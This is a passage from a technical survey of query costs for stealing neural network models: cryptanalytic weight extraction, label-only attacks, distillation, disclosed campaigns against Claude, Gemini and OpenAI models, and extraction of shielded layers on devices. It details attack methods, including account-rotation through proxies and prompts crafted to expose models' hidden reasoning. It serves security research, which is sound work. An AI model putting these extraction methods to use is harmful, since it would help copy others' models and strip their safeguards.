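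The attacker doesn't know which bends belong to the same neuron, but can test this without further queries. Two bends from one first-layer neuron give directions that all lie in one plane (or its equivalent in more dimensions), while bends from different neurons almost never do. Carlini and colleagues found that numerical errors cause a false match about once in a million comparisons, and they removed these by testing points in groups of three. The comparisons take a lot of computing time because a million points form about 500 billion pairs.

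After removing the recovered layers, the attacker can run the same test on the next one. Deeper layers need more intersection points because inactive neurons hide some of the weights, as they do when the model returns numeric outputs. If every neuron were active half the time, independently of the others, about 15 points would almost always be enough to reveal all the weights of a neuron with 256 inputs. But Carlini and colleagues found that some neurons in their trained network were active so rarely that the later layers could need millions of points, compared with a few thousand for the early ones.

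The attacker must still find each neuron's sign. In the 2024 attack, the attacker moves along the decision boundary in both directions from an intersection point and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. On the side where the neuron is active, changes in its value reach later layers, so later neurons tend to switch sooner and the distance tends to be shorter. The effect is weak in the middle layers, where later neurons changed only about 1.2 times as fast on the active side, so the attacker repeats the test at many points and takes a majority vote. If each vote is right 55% of the time, 99% confidence requires about 1,000 points per neuron.

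### Networks with up to four hidden neurons

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first label-only attack to recover weights in practice. The attack treats a network with n hidden neurons as a collection of linear functions, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons. An attacker who recovers n + 1 suitable functions from this collection can work out all the weights.

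The attacker cannot see which combination applies at a given boundary point, so they start from 8 × 2^n random places and hope to hit all the combinations they need. At each boundary point they measure the direction of the boundary coordinate by coordinate, as above. With d inputs and a search precision of ε, the number of queries is about

8 × 2^n × d × log₂(1/ε).

For a 2048-4-1 network and a precision of 10^−14, the formula gives 12.2 million queries, and the attack used 11.9 million. The published totals range from 2^17.3 to 2^26.7 queries. The table shows results for each network at the finer of the two precisions tested. The worst-case error again compares raw outputs, here after allowing for a constant factor that cannot be determined from labels.

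| Network | Weights | Queries | Queries per weight | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-2-1, pairs of digits | 1,570 | 2^20.3 | 834 | 2^−12.0 to 2^−20.6 |
| 3072-2-1, pairs of photo classes | 6,146 | 2^22.2 to 2^22.3 | 795 to 834 | 2^−12.3 to 2^−13.6 |
| 2048-4-1, random weights | 8,196 | 2^23.5 | 1,457 | 2^−13.7 |
| 25120-4-1, random weights | 100,484 | 2^26.7 | 1,063 | 2^−13.0 |
| 32-2-2-1, random weights | 70 | 2^17.6 | 2,761 | 2^−18.2 |
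| 1024-2-2-1, random weights | 2,054 | 2^22.5 | 2,868 | 2^−14.2 |

The network with 100,484 weights has only four hidden neurons and is large because it has 25,120 inputs. The method cannot handle many more neurons, because each extra one doubles the number of queries. By the same formula, the 784-32-1 network that the differential attack extracted with 2^19.2 numeric queries would need about 2^50 label-only queries. The offline computation grows even faster, in proportion to n × 2^(n² + n + k) for k hidden layers. The attack also works only on models with a single output, which sort inputs into two classes.

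In a label-only attack, all the precision has to come from the attacker's choice of inputs, because the labels carry no numerical detail. On the 2048-4-1 network, a search precision of 10^−12 gave a worst-case error of 2^−3.8, or about 0.07, which is already rather coarse. Changing the search precision to 10^−14 took 14% more queries and made the error about 1,000 times smaller. A service that accepts only 8-bit pixels allows steps no finer than about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the attack in this form would almost certainly fail.

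### The 935,370-parameter network

Carlini and colleagues developed an attack whose query count does not grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The largest network they attacked sorts small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. It has 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 neurons, a fourth of 64, and 935,370 parameters. Its accuracy on test images is low, at 52%, but about normal for a fully connected network on this task.

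The attack recovered the weights to at least 18 bits of precision in most cases and found the correct sign for all 832 hidden neurons. On a 256-core machine, recovering the weights took about 16 hours and finding the signs took about 8.5 hours.

Several steps, however, used information that a real attacker would not have, so these results are not a black-box extraction. The researchers calculated the boundary's directions from the network's own weights instead of searching for them with queries. When attacking each layer, they assumed that they already knew all earlier layers perfectly. They skipped grouping the points by neuron, which they estimated would take weeks if done naively, and checked afterwards that the grouping would have worked. For the signs, they took the intersection points and the boundary's directions as given. Ito and colleagues add that the program detected switching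 neurons by reading the network's internal state. The experiment shows that the geometry works on a network of this size, but it gives no total number of queries.

Carlini and colleagues later added a complete black-box demonstration to their paper. According to Ito and colleagues, the target was an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Its designers made the weight vectors in each hidden layer perpendicular to one another and adjusted the biases so that each neuron was active about half the time. This makes the signs much easier to find than in a trained network.

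### Complete extraction of trained networks

Following the boundary to find signs is difficult with real queries because small errors in the measured direction look like bends, large steps can miss real bends, and the attacker has to measure the direction again every time an earlier neuron switches. The September 2026 attack by Ito and colleagues instead finds the signs from the intersection points it has already collected.

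It compares the boundary's directions on the two sides of a bend. On the inactive side, the direction depends only on the other neurons. On the active side, the target neuron adds a contribution along its own weights:

v_on = v_off + β·w

Here v_on and v_off are the perpendicular directions on the two sides, w is the neuron's weight vector translated into input coordinates, and β is the neuron's influence on the decision. The cosine of the angle between w and v_off should behave much like a random number centred on zero. The cosine for v_on should vary more, because v_on contains some of w.

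For a layer of d neurons, after correcting for directions that many neurons share, the researchers predict that the cosine has a variance of about 2/d on the inactive side and 6/d on the active side. The difference between the two squared cosines has a mean of 4/d and a standard deviation of about 8.9/d. With N points, the mean difference is 0.45 × √N standard errors from zero, so about 45 points are enough for a clear result of three standard errors.

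In a test on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the new method correctly identified 506 of 510 signs using 50 points per neuron, while the walking method identified 337 using the same points. Both methods had exact weights and boundary directions, so the test provides little evidence of how well they handle errors.

The full attack used only the labels that the target networks returned. These networks had 784 inputs, ten outputs, and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and were trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

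| Training images | Hidden layers | Points collected | Total queries | Queries after collection | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits | 4 | 20,000 | 2^32.31 | 0.8 million | 98.48% |
| clothing | 4 | 20,000 | 2^32.30 | 8.7 million | 100.00% |
| digits | 6 | 400,000 | 2^36.62 | 13 million | 99.95% |
| clothing | 6 | 400,000 | 2^36.62 | 20 million | 99.74% |

The attack recovered all 64 hidden neurons in both smaller networks, and 93 and 95 of the 96 in the larger ones. The missing neurons were active on at most 1% of random inputs. For the recovered neurons, the estimated weight vectors differed from the true ones by less than 0.00001 when each vector was scaled to length one.

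The agreement figures come from 100,000 random-noise inputs, and the paper doesn't report agreement on images. The lowest figure is for a network with no missing neurons, so small errors in the weights probably caused those disagreements.

After collection, the attacker used the remaining queries to complete and check the weights. In deep layers, bends caused by a later neuron can look as if they belong to the layer under attack, and so can several bends that share one flat piece of the boundary. To reject the first kind of false candidate, the attacker predicts where else a real neuron would bend the boundary and queries the model to check. The attacker also searches for points that reveal missing weights. Together, these steps took less than 0.2% of the queries in every case.

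### What one intersection point costs

Dividing the totals by the number of points gives about 266,000 queries per point for the smaller digit network and about 264,000 for the other three. The counts are similar because they depend mainly on the number of inputs, which is 784 in all four networks. Measuring 784 coordinates on each side of a bend takes about 1,570 searches, so 265,000 queries comes to about 170 per search. The actual number per search is probably lower, because the 265,000 also includes the queries used to find the bend and measure the direction before moving along the boundary. Depth affects the total almost entirely by changing the number of points.

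If the number of queries per point grows in proportion to the number of inputs, a network with 3,072 inputs needs about a million queries per point. Carlini and colleagues used about 700,000 points to find the signs for the 935,370-parameter network, across all neurons and layers. At a million queries each, that is roughly 700 billion queries, or 2^39. The newer method would need fewer points for the signs, but the weights in the later layers could still need millions of points, so a complete black-box attack would probably take at least 2^40 queries.

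### Whether the count grows exponentially with depth

The title of the 2024 paper describes the attack as polynomial-time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, presented at CRYPTO 2026. The claim assumes that the attacker can find intersection points for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries, and they argue that this assumption fails in deep networks.

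Researchers trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer and measured how often each neuron was active on random inputs. In each layer, they looked for the neuron closest to being always on or always off. The probability that a random input put this neuron in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth.

They then collected a million intersection points and counted how many belonged to each neuron. A neuron's share was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is active and 2p(1 − p) is the chance that two random inputs leave it in different states. That chance is 0.5 for a neuron that is active half the time and about 0.000002 for one that is inactive on only one input in a million. The attacker would have to collect about 250,000 times as many points to find the second neuron as often as the first. If the rarest state becomes rarer by a constant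 factor with each layer, the number of queries grows exponentially with depth.

An attacker's copy can leave out neurons that are almost always off and still be right on nearly every input. Persistent neurons, which are almost always on, affect nearly every answer. Ito and colleagues left a single persistent neuron out of the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. The error in the recovered weights shrank at first as they added more points, then levelled off. The error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the network's width.

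The same paper also proposes a workaround called cross-layer extraction. If a neuron is always on, its ReLU has no effect, so it passes a linear function of its inputs to the next layer. The attacker can then treat a neuron in the next layer as if it received inputs from both the ordinary neurons just before it and the layer before those. From that neuron's intersection points, the attacker can recover the weights on both sets of inputs, including the always-on neuron's contribution.

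The second neuron in the 2-2-1 example shows why this is good enough. Replacing 3·max(x₁ − x₂, 0) with 3·(x₁ − x₂) changes the score wherever x₁ is less than x₂, but the score stays positive there, so no label changes and the attacker doesn't need to know where the neuron switches.

If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker can recover only combinations of their weights, but these are enough to reproduce the neurons' joint effect. In tests on networks whose fourth layer contained 1, 2 or 13 persistent neurons, the recovered combinations matched the true ones to within an angle of about 10^−8. Three or four intersection points were enough to tell whether a group belonged to the same neuron in the next layer.

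Whether the reply succeeds depends on how accurate a copy the attacker wants. If a copy treats m neurons as permanently on or off, and each of them is in its other state on at most a share ε of inputs, the copy is right on at least 1 − mε of inputs. With ten such neurons and ε of one in a million, that is 99.999%, which is accurate enough for almost any attacker. A copy that is right on every input still takes exponentially many queries, because the attacker must find the rare exceptions. Neurons that change state somewhat more often are harder to ignore but still hard to find. Ten neurons that each change state on one input in a thousand could make 1% of the answers wrong if the attacker ignores them, and finding them takes hundreds of times as many points as finding ordinary neurons.

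The evidence for cross-layer extraction is also incomplete. Ito and colleagues describe both their attack and the 2024 one as entirely theoretical because they assume that the attacker can measure intersection points without error. The September 2026 attack dealt with real measurement errors, but it found no persistent neurons in its small networks and used the cross-layer idea only to fill in certain missing weights.

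Even for those small networks, the attack needed 20 times as many points with six hidden layers as with four, or about 4.5 times as many for each added layer. Rarely active neurons are probably part of the reason, since they hide the weights attached to them. If this exponential growth continued, eight hidden layers would need about 2^41 queries. But Ito and colleagues tested only two depths and may have collected more points than they needed. The same increase would also fit polynomial growth, with the count proportional to the depth to the power 7.4. The difference may not matter much in practice, because either kind of growth quickly leads to a very large number of queries.

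### Labels compared with numbers

The next table compares the label-only counts with some of the numeric-output counts from the previous section. The 784-64-64-10 figures are from the attack by Shen and colleagues, which doesn't assume a known architecture. The other numeric-output figures are from the differential attack.

| Output | Network | Hidden layers | Queries | Queries per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
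| numeric | 784-32-1 | 1 | 2^19.2 | 24 |
| label | 784-2-1 | 1 | 2^20.3 | 834 |
| numeric | 784-64-64-10 | 2 | 2^23.0 to 2^23.7 | 153 to 248 |
| label | 1024-2-2-1 | 2 | 2^22.5 | 2,868 |
| numeric | 40-20-10-10-1 | 3 | 2^17.8 | 206 |
| label | 784-10, with four layers of 16 between | 4 | 2^32.3 | 395,000 |
| label | 784-10, with six layers of 16 between | 6 | 2^36.6 | 7.6 million |

With one hidden layer, the label-only attack used about 35 times as many queries per weight as the numeric attack. With two, the ratio is between 12 and 19, although the label-only network has four hidden neurons and the numeric one has 128. The four-layer label-only network took about 1,900 times as many queries per weight as the three-layer numeric one, and the six-layer label-only network took about 37,000 times as many. These differences can't all be attributed to the labels, because the networks also differ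 in depth and shape, and the table has no numeric count for four or six hidden layers.

A fairer comparison is the number of queries needed to measure a single neuron once. With 784 inputs, the original differential attack uses 6,268 queries to measure a neuron at a critical point, while the label-only attack uses about 265,000 for an intersection point. That is about 42 times as many, which is close to the ratio for one hidden layer. The increase makes sense because the label-only attack runs a binary search each time the original attack would read a score.

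The rest of the gap comes from the number of points. Attacks on numeric outputs measured about three critical points per neuron in a first layer. The label-only attack collected about 310 intersection points per hidden neuron in the four-layer networks and about 4,200 in the six-layer ones. Attacks on deep networks with numeric outputs also need extra points, and Ito and colleagues expect persistent neurons to cause the same problem for them. A numeric attack on the six-layer network would therefore probably need more queries per weight than the table's shallow examples, and the true penalty for seeing only labels would be smaller than 37,000.

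The label-only counts could also fall substantially. Determining 13,472 weights to 25 binary digits each from ten-way labels takes at least about 100,000 queries, and the attack on the four-layer networks used about 50,000 times as many. Ito and colleagues call more efficient collection of points an important goal for future work.

Recovering the first hidden layer early could reduce the number of queries needed for later points. If that layer has 16 neurons, every direction of the decision boundary is a combination of their weight vectors, so once the attacker knows those vectors, measuring a direction should take only about 16 searches instead of 784. That could reduce the queries per point from 265,000 to between 5,000 and 10,000, and the total for a four-layer network to a few hundred million. The published attack cannot do this because it collects all its points before recovering any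 layer. Errors in the first layer would also carry over into every later measurement, and the reduction is smaller when the first layer is wide. With 256 neurons and 3,072 inputs, it would be a factor of 12 at most.

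## Query counts for training a copy on the model's answers

An attacker who wants a model that behaves like the original, but doesn't need its exact weights, can train one on the original's answers, which is called distillation. Distilling an image classifier takes from a few hundred to about 20 million queries, depending mostly on the data the attacker already has. Developers of large language models have disclosed distillation campaigns of 100,000 to 151 million queries, but these figures are harder to interpret because the size of a campaign is a poor guide to the quality of the copy.

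### The training loop

The attack repeats four steps:

1. Choose a batch of inputs.
2. Send them to the original and record the answers.
3. Train the copy to give the same answers.
4. Measure agreement on inputs kept out of training, and go back to the first step if it is too low.

Each input needs only one query, however often the training program reuses the answer. The training itself happens on the attacker's own machines.

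Measuring agreement also takes queries, because the attacker needs the original model's labels for the test inputs. If the true agreement is about 95%, roughly 1,800 test inputs are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point, 19 times out of 20. An attacker with a training set of a few hundred inputs could therefore use more queries to check the copy than to train it.

An attacker with a fixed set of inputs can send all the queries at once, through any number of accounts, because no query depends on an earlier answer. An attacker who chooses new inputs based on where the copy's predictions are still uncertain has to work in rounds, although each round can contain thousands of queries.

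### Accuracy, data and the number of parameters

The 2-2-1 network from the earlier sections shows how the number of queries depends on the target accuracy. Along the line x₂ = 2, between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 16, the network's label changes once, at x₁ = 8.5. Suppose the network returns only labels, and the attacker queries n random points on this stretch and puts the copy's boundary halfway between the last positive point and the first negative one. The copy is then wrong on about 1/(2n) of the stretch on average. Fifty queries give about 99% agreement, and 500 give about 99.9%.

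With distillation, cutting the error by a factor of ten takes ten times as many queries. By contrast, the label-only weight-recovery attack by Chen and colleagues made its error about 1,000 times smaller with 14% more queries. Distillation therefore needs relatively few queries to reach 90% or 95% agreement, but a very large number to reach 99.9999%.

In this example, an attacker who chooses each point to halve the interval needs only six queries for 99% agreement and nine for 99.9%. Halving works this well only because the input is a single number. An image classifier's decision boundary is a surface with many bends in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Even for a flat boundary in d dimensions, the error from training on the labels of n random points falls only about as fast as d/n.

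The number of parameters matters much less. The query count for distillation depends mainly on how complicated the model's answers are on the inputs the attacker cares about. Suppose we replace each hidden neuron in the 2-2-1 network with two identical ones and give each half the outgoing weight. The network now has 17 parameters instead of nine, but its answers are the same, so training a copy takes the same number of queries. Real networks don't consist of duplicates, but many have far more parameters than their task requires.

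This is why the attacker's own data is so important. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two inputs and a decision boundary that is a straight line through the origin. The line has one parameter, and two labelled points are enough to estimate it. Adding a separate straight piece at each end of the line, outside the range of inputs the model is meant for, leaves an attacker who doesn't know that range with five parameters to estimate and a need for at least six points. With two extra pieces at each end, this attacker has nine parameters to estimate and needs at least ten points. An attacker who knows the range can ignore the extra pieces.

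### Attackers with suitable inputs

Researchers have gradually found ways to train copies with fewer answers or less suitable data. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues retrained copies on the answers of services that returned only labels, which accounts for many of the extra queries their label-only attacks needed. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy et al., 2019) used a surrogate dataset of images gathered for some other purpose. Jagielski and colleagues needed only 250 queries on house numbers because the copy learned from unlabelled photographs and needed the answers only to match the right digits to what it had learned.

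Shafran and colleagues investigated how much of this success comes from choosing queries well and how much from having the right data. They describe each attacker by the in-distribution inputs they hold (inputs like those in the original's training set), the other inputs they use, and their rule for choosing which ones to send. The in-distribution data mattered far more than the rule, and adding images from elsewhere made little difference. Once the attacker had even a small amount of in-distribution data, the original mainly supplied labels, and its answers revealed little else about its decision boundary.

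The researchers got part of their evidence by altering the model under attack. When the original model's confidence in an answer fell below a set threshold, a second model with different decision boundaries answered instead. They designed these decoy boundaries to be about as hard to learn as the real ones. Training the copy on answers to unrelated images then taught it little about the real task, and an attacker without suitable data could compensate only by sending more queries. A provider could use the same method as a defence, but an honest user whose photograph got a low confidence score would also receive the decoy's answer.

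Shafran and colleagues report that 3,000 in-distribution images are enough to extract a classifier for CIFAR-10, the set of 60,000 small photographs from the previous section. Those images make up 5% of the set, several times the 1% limit that Zhang and colleagues assume for an attacker on a device.

The value of such an attack depends on what labels cost elsewhere. Labelling all 60,000 images would cost about $2,000 through Google's labelling service or $2,400 through Amazon's. Using the Amazon figure, Shafran and colleagues calculate that an attacker who sends 3,000 queries saves money if each costs less than $0.80.

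This comparison is generous to the attacker. Someone who already has the 3,000 images could pay people to label only those, which would cost $120 at Amazon's price of $0.04 per image. If the original model is just a labelling service, its answers are worth buying only when they cost less than $0.04 each. But this conclusion depends on the task. People can label a photograph of a frog in seconds, while labelling a medical scan takes a specialist, and a worked solution to a hard programming problem may take hours of skilled work. For those tasks, a cheap labelling service would be valuable to an attacker.

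### Attackers who invent their inputs

Data-free attacks don't require the attacker to have any images. In the attack that Truong and colleagues published in 2021, a second network, the generator, creates inputs on which the copy and the original disagree as much as possible. The copy trains on the original's answers to these inputs, then the generator produces new inputs on which the two disagree. The attacker can't see inside the original to calculate how changing an input would affect the answer, so this has to be estimated from further queries.

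In the cost comparison by Shafran and colleagues, copying a CIFAR-10 classifier takes 20 million queries, about 6,700 times as many as for the attacker with 3,000 suitable images. They estimate that a random input falls within the distribution of a CIFAR-10 model about once in ten million tries, so collecting 3,000 such inputs by chance would take about 30 billion queries, and 20 million random queries would yield about two. For MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the chance is about one in 10,000, so 3,000 suitable inputs would take about 30 million queries.

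The attacker pays nothing to collect inputs for a data-free attack, but at 20 million queries the attack costs less than labelling the dataset only if each query costs less than $0.00012. Later researchers have tried to reduce the number of queries. An attacker is unlikely to need a data-free attack against an ordinary image classifier, because suitable photographs are free on the internet. The attack makes more sense when the original model's data is private, or when the attacker doesn't know what the inputs should look like.

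### Labels compared with probabilities

Hiding the scores probably hinders distillation less than it hinders weight recovery. Companies usually train classifiers on human-provided labels that have no probabilities attached, so an attacker who receives only labels is in the same position as a developer with a labelled dataset.

Probabilities still reduce the number of queries needed. An answer of 55% cat and 40% dog shows that the photograph is close to the boundary between those two classes, which the label "cat" alone does not. The size of the reduction depends on the model. It is very large for logistic regression, where the attacker can use probabilities to solve for the model exactly. When distilling a deep network, the attacker uses them only as more detailed training data.

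Shafran and colleagues gave their attackers the full list of probabilities, which helps an attacker more than the label alone, and still found that the attackers' own data mattered most. Their results therefore don't provide a query count for services that return only labels, where the same attackers would need at least as many queries.

### Combining recovered weights with distillation

*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, October 2026) combines distillation with the label-only weight recovery described in the previous section. The attack first recovers the weights of as many neurons as it can, up to scale and sign. It then estimates the biases, fits a new output layer to the original model's labels, searches for the signs that give the best agreement, and trains the remaining parameters while leaving the recovered weights almost unchanged.

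The combination didn't reduce the number of queries. On six small networks with 32 to 256 hidden neurons, trained on artificial clusters of points, the weight-recovery stage used between 704,964 and 12,027,750 labels per run. The later fitting stages used between 29,024 and 211,024. Even the smallest weight-recovery count was more than three times the largest fitting count.

The fitting counts are also higher than necessary, because the program requested the same labels up to 14 times. The 211,024 requests covered only 16,024 different inputs, so an attacker who saved the answers would need about one-thirteenth as many queries for this stage.

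For the four larger artificial networks, the extra labels did not improve agreement with the originals on ordinary test data. The combined attack and plain distillation both agreed with the originals on 100% of test inputs. On the two smallest networks, the combined attack reached 99.3% and 100%, while distillation reached 96.1% and 98.6%.

Its clearest advantage was on CIFAR-10. The two target networks had the same layer widths as the 935,370-parameter network that Carlini and colleagues attacked, and about the same accuracy, 52%. One used ordinary ReLU neurons, and the other used leaky ReLU neurons, which multiply negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

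| Target on CIFAR-10 | Hidden neurons recovered | Agreement, combined attack | Agreement, distillation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 499 of 832 | 56.4% | 50.3% |
| leaky ReLU | 807 of 832 | 58.3% | 52.9% |

Both methods trained on the original model's labels for about 20,000 photographs, or one photograph for every 47 parameters. The gain was five to six percentage points on these photographs, but Biswas and colleagues also used them to decide when to stop training, so the figures may be slightly too high. Each comparison comes from a single run.

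The main objection is that the two methods had different query budgets. The CIFAR-10 runs aimed to collect up to 1.5 million intersection points, compared with 200,000 for the largest artificial networks, so their weight recovery probably took more than 12 million labels. An attacker with that many extra queries could have used them to label more images, though it is unclear whether that would have closed the gap. For a rate limit, the relevant comparison is between the two methods at the same number of queries.

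The weight recovery also relied on information that no attacker would have: the original's exact slopes, the gaps between its scores, the states of its hidden neurons and some of its true weights. When Biswas and colleagues removed only the gaps between scores, the number of recovered neurons in one network fell from 142 to 24 out of 256. A real attacker would need further queries to replace all of this information, so the label counts are much too low for a complete attack. The distillation baseline also had some help, since it started from the original's biases and output layer in the runs with recorded query counts.

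The experiment is more useful as evidence about how a copy's weights relate to its behaviour. The leaky ReLU copy had the right weight directions for 97% of its hidden neurons but disagreed with the original on more than 40% of photographs. A copy of one of the artificial networks had the right directions for only 139 of 256 hidden neurons but agreed with its original on every test input. About half of the recovered neurons had the wrong sign, which is no better than guessing. Fitting the output layer to the labels raised agreement from 14% to 100%.

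### Disclosed campaigns against language models

With language models, distillation means training on the model's written answers. Developers report its scale in exchanges. Each exchange is one prompt and its reply, so it counts as one query. An exchange can carry far more information than a label. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, so a 1,000-token reply carries at most 15,600 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a choice among ten labels. Real text carries much less than this because most of it is predictable.

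Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives one of the first published counts. It describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini, Google's language model, write out its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. The range of questions suggested that the attackers wanted to reproduce this reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign while it was under way and says it protected the reasoning, so the count is for an attempted copy rather than a successful one.

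Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed much larger campaigns against its model Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, or roughly 700 exchanges per account. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five.

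| Company | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not named | disclosed February 2026 | over 100,000 prompts | – | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| DeepSeek | disclosed February 2026 | over 150,000 | part of the 24,000 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | disclosed February 2026 | over 3.4 million | hundreds | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | disclosed February 2026 | over 13 million | part of the 24,000 | Anthropic |
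| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Anthropic |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | over 12.1 million | – | Anthropic |

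The number of exchanges per account varied widely. On its busiest day, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account. Zhipu sent 770,609 exchanges through one part of its operation in ten days, or about 280 per account per day if all of them went through its 273 accounts. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests across 5,380 accounts over ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day, which is fewer than many ordinary customers send.

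The accounts mostly came from proxy services, which resell access to people and companies that the developers don't serve. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Different companies sometimes used the same accounts, so the totals in the table can't be added together. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second.

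These totals are not counts of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned its replies as if their own models had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In preparation, one company sent over 12,000 test requests to find out which prompts would reveal Claude's reasoning.

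The totals can also be too low, because developers count only the traffic they detect and attribute. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors and trained on them. A company that does this doesn't need to send any queries of its own.

The campaigns also show how easily a language-model company can obtain in-distribution data. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent Claude conversations between their own models and their users, which contain the kind of requests a copy will have to handle. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one of its models partly to gather such conversations. For these companies, Claude was a labelling service much like the image classifiers that Shafran and colleagues studied, except that Claude's answers would be slow and expensive to buy from people.

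Other disclosures support the general picture but don't add comparable counts. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Five of them also appear in Anthropic's accounts, and the sixth is StepFun.

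The advisory's timeline is wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in early 2025.

On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that began by early July and aimed to extract its models' protected reasoning. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot.

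Nearly all of these figures come from the companies whose models were the targets. These companies have server records that outsiders lack, but they also have commercial and political interests in the subject. Anthropic, for instance, uses its February figures to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. The request counts are probably reliable, but it is much harder to establish from server records how much distillation contributed to the resulting models.

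### What a copy gains

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation let the companies they name develop models significantly faster and more cheaply. They call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek extracted from other models.

Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can significantly improve coding, reasoning and the use of software tools with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, though it doesn't say how many are needed. It also found that a copy can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the exchanges contain little about either subject, because better general reasoning helps with almost every task. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

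Training a copy on the model's answers does not recover the original's weights. The copy usually has a different architecture, and its parameters always come from its maker's training program. OpenAI says that the operators it caught obtained the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, not by breaking its encryption or getting into a database.

Even the largest campaign, Alibaba's, fell far short of the information needed to determine a large model's weights. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, has 16 trillion bits of weights. Determining them all from Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would require about 106,000 bits from each exchange. At 15.6 bits per token, that is about 6,800 tokens of completely unpredictable text in every reply.

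Someone who only wants a useful model doesn't need the original's weights, but a copy without them can behave differently from the original on unusual inputs. Biswas and colleagues tested their copies on artificial inputs outside the usual data range. Distilled copies that had agreed with the originals on every ordinary test input agreed on only 33% to 53% of these. Copies with partly recovered weights agreed on 28% to 61%, which was not reliably better. A distilled copy is therefore a poor guide to how the original will respond to an input that neither its users nor the attacker has tried.

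## Query counts against one protected part of a network on a device

An attacker who can send inputs directly to a shielded block and read its numerical outputs needs far fewer queries than one who sees only the whole network's outputs. Extracting a shielded linear layer with 4,096 inputs takes 4,097 queries, and one run of the model can supply hundreds of them. Masking the numbers that leave the secure hardware can make such queries useless, but most masking schemes fast enough for practical use have been broken.

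Whole-network attacks need many queries mainly because of the layers around the target. Earlier layers restrict the values that can reach it, and later layers mix its outputs together, block some of them with inactive neurons and sometimes reduce them to a label. An attacker who queries a shielded block at its edge avoids these obstacles, so the query count depends on the depth of the block, regardless of how deep the rest of the network is.

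### Solving a linear layer

A linear layer with d inputs multiplies them by a table of weights W and adds a list of biases b:

y = Wx + b

If the attacker sends all zeros, the layer returns b. If they send a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, it returns the i-th column of W plus b. After d + 1 queries they know every weight and bias.

Suppose a device protects only the output layer of the 2-2-1 network from the earlier sections, y = 2h₁ − 3h₂ + 0.5. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return 0.5, 2.5 and −2.5. Subtracting the first output from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −3.

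The number of outputs doesn't affect the query count, because each query returns all of them. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights and takes 4,097 queries to extract, so each query reveals 4,096 parameters on average. The differential attack on whole networks needed at least 24 queries for each weight.

An attacker who only records ordinary traffic can also solve the layer, because any d + 1 input-output pairs are enough if no input is a weighted average of the others (negative weights allowed). Recorded inputs are often similar, which magnifies rounding errors, so this attacker should collect more than d + 1 pairs.

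A cap just below d + 1 would give little protection. With 2,000 queries, the attacker learns the biases and the exact weights on 1,999 of the 4,096 inputs. The minimum of d + 1 queries assumes that weights can be any real number. If they are whole numbers from 0 to 15, the attacker can send an input with a 1 in one position and a 16 in another and recover two weights from the resulting sum, which nearly halves the count.

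### Pairs per inference

A transformer, the usual design for language models, applies each linear layer separately to every token of the prompt. A 512-token prompt therefore supplies 512 pairs, and nine such prompts are enough for the 4,096-input layer.

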